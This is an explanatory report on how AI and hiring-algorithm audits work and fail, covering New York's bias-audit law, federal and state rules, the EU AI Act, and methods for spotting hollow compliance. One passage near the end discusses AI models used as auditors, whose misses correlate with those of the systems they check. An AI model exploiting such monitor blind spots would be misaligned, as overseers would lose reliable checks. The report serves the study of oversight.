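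In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the old federal rule of thumb. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger and later sample, report that 53 per cent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. If each ratio independently had a 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 30 ratios would have about an even chance of containing at least one below that level.

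Employers may also be publishing mainly the audits with favorable results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report that showed low ratios for two groups, and the researchers could not establish why. A lawyer might reasonably advise an employer to withhold a bad audit, because the city's fines are small compared with the cost of a discrimination suit. The federal retreat that Burrows opposes may make publishing a bad audit somewhat less risky, but applicants can still sue.

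Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83 per cent of the audits lacked this information for some of the people the tool had assessed. The law requires the audit to report how many people it left out for this reason. Gerchick and colleagues used those counts to work out how far the missing people could change each result. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n* who applied, and *x* further applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

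s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose the recruiting company's model selects 30 per cent of men (300 of 1,000) and 28 per cent of women (140 of 500), and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. The published impact ratio for women is 28 ÷ 30, or 0.93. If all 200 were women and the model rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 140 ÷ 700, or 20 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. If the model selected them all instead, the ratio would rise to 1.62.

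By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is deliberately extreme, since the missing people will hardly ever all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Even under this milder assumption, many audits cannot establish what their readers want to know.

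Some audits barely tested the tool. Employers are allowed to use artificial test data when they don't have enough real applicants, and 16 per cent of the reports were based on it. In one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

Three-quarters of the reports used real applicants, but the law lets auditors pool applicants from several employers and jobs. Pooling makes the sample larger, but it can hide bias within each kind of job. Suppose the model selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for jobs in human resources. The impact ratio is 0.60 in each kind of job, against women in engineering and against men in human resources. When the applicants are pooled, the model selects 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, and the ratio is 1.00. Dunham (2026),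 in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

For tools that score people, the law also requires the auditor to calculate the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a gap in the shortlist as easily as an average score can. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a post, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer shortlists the top 50 and 40 of them are men, 8 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women reach the shortlist, and the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.25. An employer could comply with the law every year without discovering this gap.

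Basic details were also often missing. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62 per cent of audits, or the date when the employer first used the tool in 86 per cent, although the law requires the date. They found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 to a report from 2024. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, and others may have stopped auditing it. Several employers posted the new report at the same address as the old one, which removed the earlier results from public view. The researchers recommend a central public archive, a standard format, and a version number for every tool.

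### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law in its first two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had properly published the results.

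Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that researchers and campaigners had already identified the 32 companies as having published audits, so these were among the employers making the most visible effort to comply. The comparison shows that the department missed defects in audits it reviewed, but it does not cover employers that posted no audit. Nobody had fully investigated the 17 potential violations, either. Still, the department had a formal workbook for these reviews and access to the city's technology office, and it used neither when judging the 32 companies.

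The department relied mostly on complaints and received few. A spokesperson told Columbia News Service that it had received none by September 2024. Even applicants who suspected that software had rejected them would have struggled to report it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

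Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's review concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. Both may be partly right, because the department needs no special power to check a public website but might need one to demand an employer's internal records.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including demonstrations of the tools and better handling of complaints. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt still expect firmer enforcement, but they work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues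 found.

The department has since become much more active, though so far mostly on other subjects. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, took over in January 2026. His first cases concerned hidden fees, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged job seekers illegally, and Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists none about bias audits. By November the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools. Law firms have an interest in giving such warnings, but a credible threat of enforcement could prompt audits before anyone pays a fine. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI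 emphasises enforcing existing laws, which include Local Law 144.

### What a fine is worth

The penalty runs from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means a tool, an applicant or a job advertisement. If it means one tool, the most an employer could owe for a year is:

$1,500 × 365 = $547,500

Suppose an audit costs $20,000, the invented figure used earlier for the recruiting company's fairness test. An employer interested only in money would pay for it if the chance of a full year's fines exceeded 3.7 per cent. If publishing the results added an average of $100,000 in legal risk, that chance would have to exceed 22 per cent. The department waited for complaints and received almost none, so the chance was surely far below either figure. A larger fine would have changed little while the chance of paying it stayed close to zero.

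Some employers avoided the required tests by giving up the tools. One employer that replied to Wright and colleagues had stopped using them for jobs in New York, and a lawyer told Columbia News Service that several clients had done the same. His clients worried that they would go back to recruiting through alumni networks and word of mouth, which had served minorities badly. It is unclear whether applicants gained, because no law makes employers publish impact ratios for their human recruiters to compare with those for the tools.

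Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers pause, measure their results and ask whether they need the tool. The law has also created work for auditors, whose mistakes are now public enough for others to learn from. These benefits are real but hard to quantify, and none of the studies establishes that the law has reduced discrimination.

### Federal agencies as their own gatekeepers

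In March 2024 the White House budget office, OMB, also imposed testing requirements on US federal agencies in a memorandum known as M-24-10. It covered AI that could affect people's rights or safety, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit. Before using such a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and have it evaluated by staff who had not built it. For systems affecting rights, the agency also had to look for unfair differences between groups. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply or stop using the system, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

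A new administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which kept the main structure, now for "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies a year to implement it. Agencies still have to test a system before deployment, assess its impact, obtain an independent review within the agency and record who accepts the risk. If an agency can't see inside a supplier's model, it has to test the model another way, such as by sending it queries and checking the answers. M-25-21 still mentions civil rights, but it dropped the separate instructions on algorithmic discrimination.

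The memorandum comes closer to a true release gate than Local Law 144 does, because the default is to stop using an untested system. But the agency still controls most of the ways around the requirements. Its own officials decide whether a system is high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work. Agencies must track waivers and report them to OMB, which makes them more visible than a New York employer's private decision that the law doesn't apply. A decision that a system is not high-impact is much easier to overlook than a waiver.

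### Hospitals that test for accuracy but not for bias

Hospitals use predictive models for tasks such as identifying patients likely to deteriorate. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65 per cent of the hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that did, 61 per cent had tested models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44 per cent had tested them for bias.

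The hospitals reported their own testing, and one quick check of one model could have justified a yes, so the survey probably overstates careful testing. The gap between the two figures is more informative, because a hospital that has gathered the data to check a model's accuracy has already done much of the work for a fairness test. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to test, so requiring every hospital to test would burden the others most.

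Most of the hospitals got their models from the company that supplied their patient-record software. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required those suppliers, if they want to keep their software certified, to show hospitals how a predictive model was developed and what is known about its validity and fairness. The rule doesn't require hospitals to test the model on their own patients. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the disclosure requirement, to reduce the burden on developers.

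A separate civil rights rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by tools that support decisions about care, but it lets them decide what is reasonable. A hospital could run a fairness test or send the supplier a questionnaire, and only the test would produce new evidence.

### Publishing, reporting and being audited

Three American states now regulate the companies that train the most capable models, and their laws combine duties that are easy to confuse. A duty to publish requires a company to describe its tests, a duty to report requires it to tell the state when something goes wrong, and a duty to be audited requires it to let an outsider check both.

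California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise certain concerns. Each violation can carry a fine of up to $1 million.

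New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

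SB 53's effect on testing is hard to isolate. The largest developers had already published safety frameworks and system cards before the law took effect in January 2026, so those documents are weak evidence that it changed their testing. However, a company that breaks its own published framework may now be breaking the law. SB 53 also defines frontier models by computing power, which makes it harder for a developer to skip a report by calling its model "not frontier", as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 in 2025.

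But the company still writes the promises. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its pledge to stop training. The law allows such changes if the developer publishes the new framework and the reasons for the change. A penalty for breaking promises may even encourage companies to write vaguer ones, since "appropriate testing" is easier to defend than "ten days of red teaming by at least five specialists". Illinois's auditors could expose a company that doesn't follow its framework, but if they check only for that, a company with an undemanding framework will pass easily.

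A $1 million fine is just 0.2 per cent of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the main duties apply. For a company that size, bad publicity or a lawsuit would probably matter more.

### Europe's postponed requirements

The EU's AI Act will require more of the recruiting company than any of the American laws. As the provider of a high-risk system, the company will have to manage risks, check its data for bias, test the system and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. These duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

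The postponement gives companies time to prepare and standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that many companies plan to follow. It also leaves applicants without the protection for another 16 months, and puts firms that hired testers for the original date at a disadvantage to competitors that waited.

For most hiring software, the provider will carry out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. The Act therefore legally blocks a system from sale until the provider signs off on it. Authorities can inspect the paperwork afterwards, order a system off the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Companies have less discretion than in New York over whether the law covers their software. A provider can argue that some listed systems pose no significant risk, but not if the system profiles individuals, as software that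 ranks job applicants does.

### Coverage, checking and cost

| Regime | Who decides what is covered | Who checks the test | Penalty | Is untested AI blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | In practice, the employer | An auditor the employer hires; the city, mostly after complaints | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | Yes on paper; a bad result blocks nothing |
| Federal memorandum M-25-21 | The agency | Agency staff outside the project | No fine; the agency must stop using the system | Yes, unless the agency grants a waiver |
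| Federal rule for hospital software | The health department, through certification | Certification bodies check disclosure | Loss of certification | No |
| State frontier laws | The state, by revenue and computing power | The company; independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million for a first violation in California and New York | No; the duties are to publish, report and, in Illinois, be audited |
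| EU AI Act, hiring software | The law, with some room for argument | Usually the provider, then market authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes, from December 2027 |

None of these regimes has a regulator examine all the evidence itself, as drug approval does. That would take a large expert staff, and a city department that received no complaints in its first year could hardly do it for every hiring tool. Fixed criteria for what a law covers would cost much less to introduce. A state can check a company's revenue in its accounts, but nobody outside an employer can see how heavily a recruiter relies on a score.

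The cost of testing falls unevenly, because a small company selling its first product can't spread it over many sales. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification might cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5 to 9 per cent of the system's price. These were forecasts for an average system, made before the Act's final text existed.

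Audits also cost small employers more per hire. A $20,000 audit adds $20 per hire for a company that recruits 1,000 people a year and $2,000 for one that recruits ten. The state frontier laws avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers from their main duties, which makes sense when larger models are more dangerous. Exempting small employers would work less well, because an applicant loses as much when a small firm's software wrongly rejects them as when a large firm's does, and small firms often use the same software as large ones.

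Customers could save money by sharing an audit, which New York already allows. The recruiting company could pay for a single large test and divide the $20,000 cost among 40 customers, at $500 each. Each customer would then need only a short check comparing the applicants who reached its shortlists with everyone who applied. Customers with very few applicants could not draw a firm conclusion from one year's figures, but they could combine them with the next year's. The law would have to put the main duty on the seller, which holds the model and the data, and leave each employer responsible for how it uses the scores.

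## Checking that a tick stands for a test, and measuring what the gate changed

A completed audit or checklist can look the same whether or not anyone did the work. In one operating room, the records showed nearly twice as many completed checklist items as the video did. A company with a release gate has to find out whether its ticks stand for real tests, and whether its teams would have run those tests anyway. AI companies have published little about either question. The most useful evidence on false records comes from people who audit computer security, company accounts and factory pollution.

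### Signs of hollow compliance

A tick is hollow if nobody ran the test or if the test could not have answered the question. Ordinary records can show several signs of a hollow tick, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How it shows in the records | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text across releases | Forms for different models share wording, sample sizes or results | Teams use a template, or one test covered several releases |
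| Results dated after approval | The results file is newer than the sign-off | Someone moved or re-saved the file |
| No failed tests in a year | Every result is a pass | Teams fix problems before the formal test |
| Threshold changed after the result | The edit history shows a change between test and approval | Someone corrected a genuine mistake |
| Products reclassified as low risk | The low-risk share jumps when the gate starts | Teams removed risky features |
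| Exceptions that never expire | Waivers have no end date, or managers renew them for the same reason | The obstacle, such as missing data, remains |

Identical text was central to a 2026 dispute over Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for security audits. Anonymous former customers alleged that 493 of 494 audit reports were nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The founders denied wrongdoing and said the accusations mixed fabricated claims with "cherry-picked screenshots" (The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026)). Delve also said that it supplied standard templates and that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions (IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026)). Templates produce identical wording, so the similarity alone can't show which side is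 right.

The American accountants' association, AICPA, has since told its peer reviewers, who check other firms' audits, how to look for copied work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reading one security audit is often not enough. If reviewers see an unreasonable timeline or other warning signs, they may take about five audits led by different partners and compare their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. The recruiting company could compare five release forms in the same way, giving little weight to identical introductions but asking for an explanation if five different models had identical selection rates.

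Some checks on an audit report take only minutes. In New York's bias audits, Gerchick and colleagues found tables where a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. Under the city's definition, no impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits contained at least one above 1, generally because auditors differed over which groups to compare. Some 2024 reports also appeared to reuse data from the period covered by the previous year's audit.

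A year without failures is suspicious only if failures were likely. Forty passes in a row would happen about 1.5 per cent of the time if one genuine test in ten fails (0.9⁴⁰), but about 45 per cent of the time if only one in fifty does. The company should estimate the failure rate from tests it trusts before it accuses anyone.

Results that cluster just inside the limit are another warning. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' pollution readings at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with independent ones. The auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors had not taken all of them. At the recruiting company, a run of impact ratios between 0.80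 and 0.82 would deserve a closer look, and so would a test that should take two weeks but was finished in an afternoon.

Reclassification and permanent exceptions are harder to detect in a single file, because each decision may look reasonable. The company could plot the monthly share of releases that teams call low risk, and have an outsider review every product that changes category shortly before launch. It could also give each exception an end date and have the publishing software block the next release after it passes.

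### Re-running a random sample

A careful forger can avoid all of these signs, so someone should also repeat some of the tests. An auditor outside the launch team lists every item ticked that year and draws a random sample without warning the teams. For each sampled item, the auditor obtains the exact model version, data and code, runs the test again and compares the results. The auditor also checks whether the test measured what the item required. Before the sample is drawn, the company should define what counts as a hollow tick, including any tick whose files are missing.

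Suppose a large company has thousands of ticked items and the auditor draws 20. If a share *h* of all ticks is hollow, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − h)²⁰

If 20 per cent of ticks have no test behind them, an auditor who checks 20 ticks at random has a 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent, chance of finding at least one. If 5 per cent have no test behind them, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, so the auditor would miss the problem more than a third of the time.

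Finding no hollow ticks does not mean there are none. The highest share still compatible with a clean sample, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of *h* that would produce a clean sample only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − h)²⁰ = 0.05, so h = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

| Ticks sampled | Chance of finding one if 20% are hollow | Chance of finding one if 5% are hollow | Hollow share still possible after finding none |
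|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 14% |
| 60 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 5% |

The recruiting company has only 40 releases a year, so an auditor who sampled 20 would check half of them and learn more. If two of the 40 ticks were hollow, the auditor would find at least one about 76 per cent of the time. If the sample were clean, there could still be up to four hollow ticks among the other 20.

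These figures assume that the auditor recognises every hollow tick in the sample. If 5 per cent of ticks are hollow and the auditor recognises only 80 per cent of those, the chance of finding at least one falls from 64 to 56 per cent. Who does the checking can matter as much as the sample size, since the New York State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations where the city had found one.

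When results don't match, the auditor should let the team explain the discrepancy before recording the tick as hollow. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that small differences in method, model version or even the timing of requests to a model can produce substantially different results. Nobody can repeat a red-teaming exercise exactly, but an auditor can read the transcripts, check how long the testers worked and retry some of their attacks.

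Repeating 20 fairness tests in full would cost $400,000 at the hypothetical price of $20,000 each. Rerunning the saved code on the saved data should cost much less, and would expose missing files, wrong versions and altered figures. But a rerun would repeat any mistake in how the applicants were chosen, so the auditor should also repeat a few tests on fresh data.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company. Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants in Gujarat, where each plant ordinarily chose and paid its own auditor. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

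Under the ordinary system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported readings as within the limit. The new arrangements cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest auditors. The plants then reduced their pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

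Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The old system's rules already required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing a plant for more than three years running, and allowed them to be decertified for inaccurate reports, but false reporting was still widespread.

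Pollution is easier to re-measure than most AI risks. A technician can return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks, but two competent red teams may find different faults in the same model. So the trial's lessons probably apply best to fairness tests with a fixed measure and saved data.

Under Illinois's law for frontier developers, each developer hires its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). These protections are useful, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year. According to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

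Evaluators of frontier models depend on developers for access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part voluntarily, and an evaluator who publishes an awkward finding may fear losing access to the next model. They list other possible sources of payment, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and an industry levy, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence on which works. An insurer would want an accurate estimate of the losses it might have to cover, but it would pay nothing for harm to rejected applicants who never sue.

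An auditor should not help build what it will later examine. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a 2001 accounting scandal, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. The recruiting company could make the same mistake by hiring one firm to design its fairness test and then certify the results.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI systems fit together, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor. More than 66 per cent were only concepts or proposals.

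Using an AI model as the auditor creates another kind of dependence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an auditor built on the same model as the system it examines is likely to share its blind spots. Suppose the system misses a fault with probability p_A, the auditor misses it with probability p_B, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss it is:

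p_A × p_B + ρ × √[p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)]

If the first model and the auditor model each miss 20 per cent of faults independently, 4 per cent of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 12 per cent. With a correlation of 1, it is 20 per cent and the auditor adds nothing. A company that pays for an automated second opinion should therefore choose an auditor from a different model family, and test both models on known faults to see whether they miss the same ones.

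### Credibility that an audit has not earned

A weak audit can do more harm than no audit if it leads people to stop looking for problems. Gerchick and colleagues quote a hiring software vendor that said its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit apparently did not report how many applicants were in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green for "clear". One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' demographic details were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

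Sixteen experts and practitioners interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024) gave similar grounds for caution, and the study concludes that New York's law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Financial auditors have a related problem, which Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap". The public tends to think an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

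Audits can still give outsiders information that a company would otherwise keep private, and even a poor audit gives critics something to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors who work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but its proposals would also make audits harder to oversell. It proposes that each report state its assumptions and level of confidence, and lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. It also proposes a body with the power to withdraw auditors' accreditation. The recruiting company's certificate could name the model version, the groups tested and the groups not tested, and expire when the model changes. An employer could then see that a test for age bias did not cover disability.

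### Introducing the gate team by team

Even if every ticked test was run, the gate may not have caused the testing. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools, including software, workshop guides and documentation templates. Most evaluations tested whether people could use the tool, and only four publications directly discussed whether it was effective. Researchers typically watched individuals work on a prepared task, which leaves out obstacles such as a manager who won't allow time for testing. The publications were chosen for variety, so four in 37 is not an estimate for the whole field.

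Berman and colleagues recommend writing down the chain of events through which a tool should achieve its purpose (its theory of change) and measuring each link. They also suggest studying whole teams at several sites, and mention difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between groups. A company can make this comparison by introducing its gate to some teams before others, as the Norwegian hospitals did with their surgical checklist.

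Suppose the company introduces the gate to half its teams in January and to the rest a year later.

| Teams | Releases tested before | Releases tested a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the gate | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Still waiting | 30% | 42% | +12 points |

effect of the gate = 20 − 12 = 8 percentage points

Testing rose by 20 points in teams with the gate, but it also rose by 12 points in teams without it, perhaps because customers had started asking for results or new software had made testing easier. A manager who looked only at the gated teams would therefore overestimate the gate's effect.

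The calculation assumes that, without the gate, testing in the gated teams would also have risen by 12 points. Nobody can observe this directly, but the company can make it more plausible by choosing at random which teams get the gate first, and by checking that testing in the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. If keen teams volunteer to go first, they might have improved faster anyway, which would make the gate look more effective than it is. Moving testers from waiting teams to gated ones would also exaggerate the gate's effect. If waiting teams start preparing for their turn, the gate will look less effective than it is.

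The company must count tests the same way in both groups. Gated teams have to file their results, while a team still waiting for the gate may leave a good test in an engineer's notebook. If the company counted only filed forms, better record-keeping would look like more testing. The auditor should search for tests in a random sample of releases from both groups, and the company should not change the wording of its checklist items during the comparison.

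Small companies will struggle to measure an effect of this size. With 100 releases in each of the four cells, the 95 per cent interval around the 8-point estimate runs from about −11 to +27 points. With 1,000 in each, it runs from about 2 to 14. Both intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats releases as independent and releases from the same team tend to resemble each other. With 40 releases a year, the recruiting company could detect only a very large effect, so it would do better to pool its figures with those of similar companies.

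### What to record besides coverage

The same comparison between gated and waiting teams works for other outcomes, and several of them matter more than the number of tests.

| Outcome | What to record | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Share of sampled tests with the right groups, measure, sample size and model version | Auditors may become stricter or more lenient over time |
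| Problems found | Number and seriousness | A rise may mean better tests or worse models |
| Problems fixed | Share that a repeat test confirms before release | Teams may mark a problem as closed without retesting |
| Releases delayed or stopped | Days lost, and the reason | Teams may blame the gate for other delays |
| Harms after release | Complaints, incidents and results for live applicants | Most people harmed never complain |
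| Staff time | Hours spent on tests, forms and reviews, counted separately | Teams may forget time spent waiting |

Whether a gate is worthwhile also depends on how much staff time it takes. For a company with 40 releases a year, an 8-point rise in coverage means about three more tested releases. If a quarter of tests find a problem, the gate leads to roughly 0.8 extra problems found a year. If its forms take ten hours per release, staff spend 400 hours a year on them, or 500 hours for each extra problem found, not counting the tests themselves. That may be worthwhile if the problem would have denied hundreds of older applicants an interview, but a shorter form might achieve the same result.

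Berman and colleagues also warn against relying on a single measure. They draw on education research, where a measure of learning may end up capturing only how well students take tests. They suggest looking for changes nobody predicted. For example, a gate might lead teams to release less often, with more changes in each release, which would make each test harder to interpret.

Harm after release is the most important outcome and usually the slowest to appear. The recruiting company can look for it before any lawsuit by calculating who reaches the top fifty in real use, for both gated and waiting teams. Berman and colleagues would also have the people a system affects help decide what counts as success. Older applicants, for example, might care less about the impact ratio than about whether a person read their application, which none of the company's fairness tests measure.
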